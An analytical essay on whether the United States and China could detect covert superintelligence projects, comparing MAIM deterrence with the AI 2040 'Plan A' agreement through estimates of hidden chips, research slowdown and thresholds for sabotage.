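In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Arnold's first concern is that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres. He would watch all three, but thinks they are unreliable measures of progress because a new algorithm, model architecture or way of learning from less data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said had surprised them. The example is weaker than he suggests, because officials could have anticipated much of R1 from DeepSeek's earlier papers. A state that withheld such papers would test his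 argument better.

He describes two possible mistakes. In a false alarm, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the opposite mistake, American agencies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

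The fear of missing a project also makes false alarms more likely, because a government that expects to be dominated if it waits will act on weaker evidence. Its rival can anticipate this and may decide to attack first. Two states could therefore fight even though neither had a project worth attacking.

Arnold also doubts that spies could keep up. A breakthrough might come faster than agencies could report it. Spies would also have to cover at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, or their Chinese counterparts. He thinks China has the easier task for now, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones have a powerful state to protect them. However, Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which foreigners can study.

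Spying carries its own risk, because an agent who can see how far a laboratory has got can probably also copy its methods. The laboratory's government could not easily tell monitoring from theft. It could also spread false reports that its researchers were behind, to try to avoid sabotage.

### The reply and the dispute over limits

Five weeks later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responded to Arnold and several other critics. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack too early, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create the same risk even without MAIM. They think escalation ladders and inspections would reduce that risk.

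This answers the objection that MAIM creates the danger, but not the objection that MAIM will fail if states cannot see their rivals' projects. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to answering the second. They point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. They add that well-resourced governments can already get information out of most laboratories.

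Both points are about companies that have made little effort to hide. A state that took the threat of sabotage seriously would tighten security and protect its buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take time and money, and that refusing all transparency would confirm the state's hostile intentions. But a government with only lawful data centres would also want to protect them from attack, so fortification would be weak evidence of a bid for dominance. MAIM would make that evidence even weaker, because it would give every government a reason to fortify.

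Critics have also objected that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the limits beyond which a rival would respond with sabotage. Its main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of MIRI, who co-wrote its draft treaty, argued that such a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take months to years according to most projections, and that with good inspections states could enforce earlier limits with a wider safety margin.

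They also defend some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined the threshold, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. However, a failure of the American power grid would be obvious, while a laboratory that moved from heavy use of AI assistants to fully autonomous research might use the same building, chips and electricity. Even a precise limit would be hard to enforce if outsiders could not tell when a laboratory had crossed it.

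Analysts at RAND argued that a state may not be deterred by the threat of a rival destroying its superintelligence project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up. If they are right, states would start more secret projects than MAIM's supporters expect, and foreign agencies would have more to find.

### An agreement that assumes some cheating

*AI 2040*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project, presents its scenario as a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The group is known for AI 2027, an earlier scenario in which AI development goes badly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

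The scenario assumes that the American government makes wise decisions and that China cheats whenever it would benefit. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the resulting safeguards in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They trace existing chips through manufacturers' customer records and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion. Once these safeguards are in place, both countries let their companies build more capable AI, raising the permitted level together.

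MIRI's draft would forbid researchers to publish methods for improving frontier AI, whereas Plan A would require AI companies to make their research public. Plan A's rule would restore some of the value of missing papers as a sign of a secret project. If honest specialists had to publish, one who stopped publishing would stand out, as the American physicists did to Flerov. But a covert project could read everything the honest specialists published.

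For this reason the agreement would hold back better algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more chips. Unlike computing power, algorithms spread to covert projects, as a team member explains in the discussion below *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's follow-up post on questions for further research.

### How much computing power China could hide

A supplement to the scenario covers covert projects, and a passage quoted in the same discussion estimates how much computing power China could divert if it began a year before the agreement and both governments acted competently. The authors are 80% confident that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that the United States would find the project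 later.

Alexander writes that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. That hidden share is just above the supplement's 80% range, so it is close to a worst case by the team's own estimate.

In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, the authors assume a smaller one of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. They compare it with about 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029:

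500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

The branch places the project under a hydroelectric dam. A dam would supply on-site power and plenty of cold water, so it might solve some of the problems that Hendrycks and Khoja see in putting a data centre underground. The Chinese team would still need far more workers and equipment than a small research group with one server.

All of these figures assume that American officials are competent. If the United States lost track of some customer records, or China began diverting chips three years early instead of one, the hidden share could be well above 1.4%. Many members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects, and the group says it still has "substantial uncertainty".

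### Why a hidden project might be slow

The authors expect the covert project to progress slowly even if nobody finds it, because they think the speed of AI research depends largely on computing power. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, go six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to eight times.

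The authors expect about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents to be used for AI research. A hidden project that used all of its 500,000 for research would have 200 times fewer. If every further tenfold cut also slowed research by a factor of six, the slowdown would be:

6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62

The hidden project would then need about 62 years to do what the rest of the world could do in one. The table below repeats the calculation for the other estimates. The calculation applies the authors' rule well beyond the tenfold cut they stated it for, so the figures are rough.

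| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Years to do one year of the world's research | Years, using the authors' 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 | 18–120 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 | 10–44 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 15 | 7–24 |

The last row fits the team's calculation, reported by Alexander, that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

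The comparison probably exaggerates how slow a covert project would be. The 100 million research chips would belong to competing companies, which repeat much of one another's work. A project with 500,000 chips would have one-fortieth as many as a single company with 20 million, and by the same rule it would need about 18 years to do a year of that company's research. It could also copy published methods, and might steal a finished model to build on.

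According to the paper, cheating is a much greater concern if the agreement begins after AI systems have taken over most AI research, since a hidden project could then start with those systems. The paper favours an agreement at least a year before that point.

### The size of project that matters

The danger of a hidden project with 500,000 chips depends partly on how many chips everyone else has. The project would have 0.25% of a world total of 200 million chips, but 2.5% if an agreement had held the total to 20 million. The scenario acknowledges that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one under a complete halt, because lawful AI development would stop while the hidden researchers slowly improved their methods.

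However, letting lawful computing power grow would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Tom Davidson, another researcher who studies intelligence explosions, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because governments could then quickly turn them over to AI research. The AI Futures Project concedes that a limit on chips would be easier to enforce than a limit on algorithms. A verification body would therefore have to choose between allowing many chips, which makes a small hidden project matter less but a collapse more dangerous, and allowing few, which means it must find much smaller projects.

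An unexpected algorithm could make any such estimate useless. Alexander writes that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, neither government can be sure the other is keeping the agreement, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a similar point about a proposal to restrict the most important research to vetted specialists from both countries. The reader argued that if those specialists found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret.

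Another reader replied to such worries that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. In tests on very small models, Gundlach and colleagues traced a similar share, 88%, to two scale-dependent changes. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow the search for better algorithms. If it would not slow the search much, the group thinks governments may have to limit total computing power instead.

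### How quickly the evidence must arrive

A detection system would have to meet very different standards depending on whether a project takes days or weeks (Abecassis), months or years (Hendrycks and Khoja), or a decade or more (AI 2040). If foreign agencies and inspectors had a 10% chance each year of finding a given hidden project, to use an invented rate, they would have about a 65% chance of finding it within a decade but less than a 1% chance within a few weeks.

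| Time the project needs | Chance of finding it before it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 5% |
| 2 years | 19% |
| 12 years | 72% |

The same intelligence agencies that would be fairly good at detecting a 12-year project would be nearly useless against two weeks of recursive self-improvement. Much of the disagreement about whether states could see a secret project therefore comes from differing views on how fast AI could improve itself. Better spying would help in every case, but no plausible improvement would leave states comfortable with a two-week window.

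The two-week figure assumes that nobody noticed the project before the recursion began. A large project would normally spend a year or more acquiring chips and staff, and agencies could look for it during that time. A small one might need so little preparation that the recursion would be the first thing anybody could notice.

The sides also expect different amounts of help from insiders. Hendrycks and Khoja point to laboratories that leak, while Arnold expects intense secrecy and counter-espionage once governments believe dominance is at stake. The AI 2040 team hopes whistleblowers, reliable lie detectors and new ways to audit AI systems without revealing private data will expose cheats. It is very confident that these would allow the two governments to rule out a covert project by 2040. Even without them, it thinks the governments would very probably have found a project with 500,000 chips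 by then, though it is less sure of this.

### How sure a government must be

The supplement addresses how many chips China could divert without giving "unambiguous evidence" of cheating. A government that reacted to weaker evidence would catch smaller diversions but would also raise more false alarms. How much certainty it should require depends on what it plans to do in response.

Suppose that acting against a project that doesn't exist does an amount of harm F, and that acting against a real one prevents an amount of harm M. Acting is better than doing nothing if the probability of a real project is greater than:

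F ÷ (F + M)

The next table applies this to three responses, with invented amounts of harm.

| Response | Harm if there is no project | Certainty needed if acting prevents harm of 100 | Certainty needed if acting prevents harm of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an inspection | 1 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Disable a data centre by cyberattack | 25 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Destroy it with missiles | 400 | 80% | 9% |

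A government that considers a rival's superintelligence very harmful but survivable would need to be 80% sure before it launched missiles, while one that expects permanent subjugation or human extinction would need to be only 9% sure. In the earlier example, a drop in publications raised a 5% probability to just under 10%, so by this reasoning the drop alone would justify a missile strike by the second government. Arnold's worry about false alarms becomes more serious as officials come to share the beliefs behind MAIM.

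The formula compares each response only with doing nothing. A government with time to inspect before acting should usually do so, because an inspection does little harm and could prevent a mistake like the invasion of Iraq. MAIM's escalation ladder and Plan A's inspections both provide less harmful steps to take before an attack. Plan A is also backed by a threat of force, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* discusses as "mutually assured compute destruction".

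Steps short of an attack, such as inspections, take time. Inspectors have to travel, negotiate access and examine logs, and a rival can delay them. If the hidden project needs ten years, the government can wait for the inspectors' report and send them back if the report is unclear. If officials believe the project needs two weeks, they may feel they have to choose between attacking on poor evidence and doing nothing.
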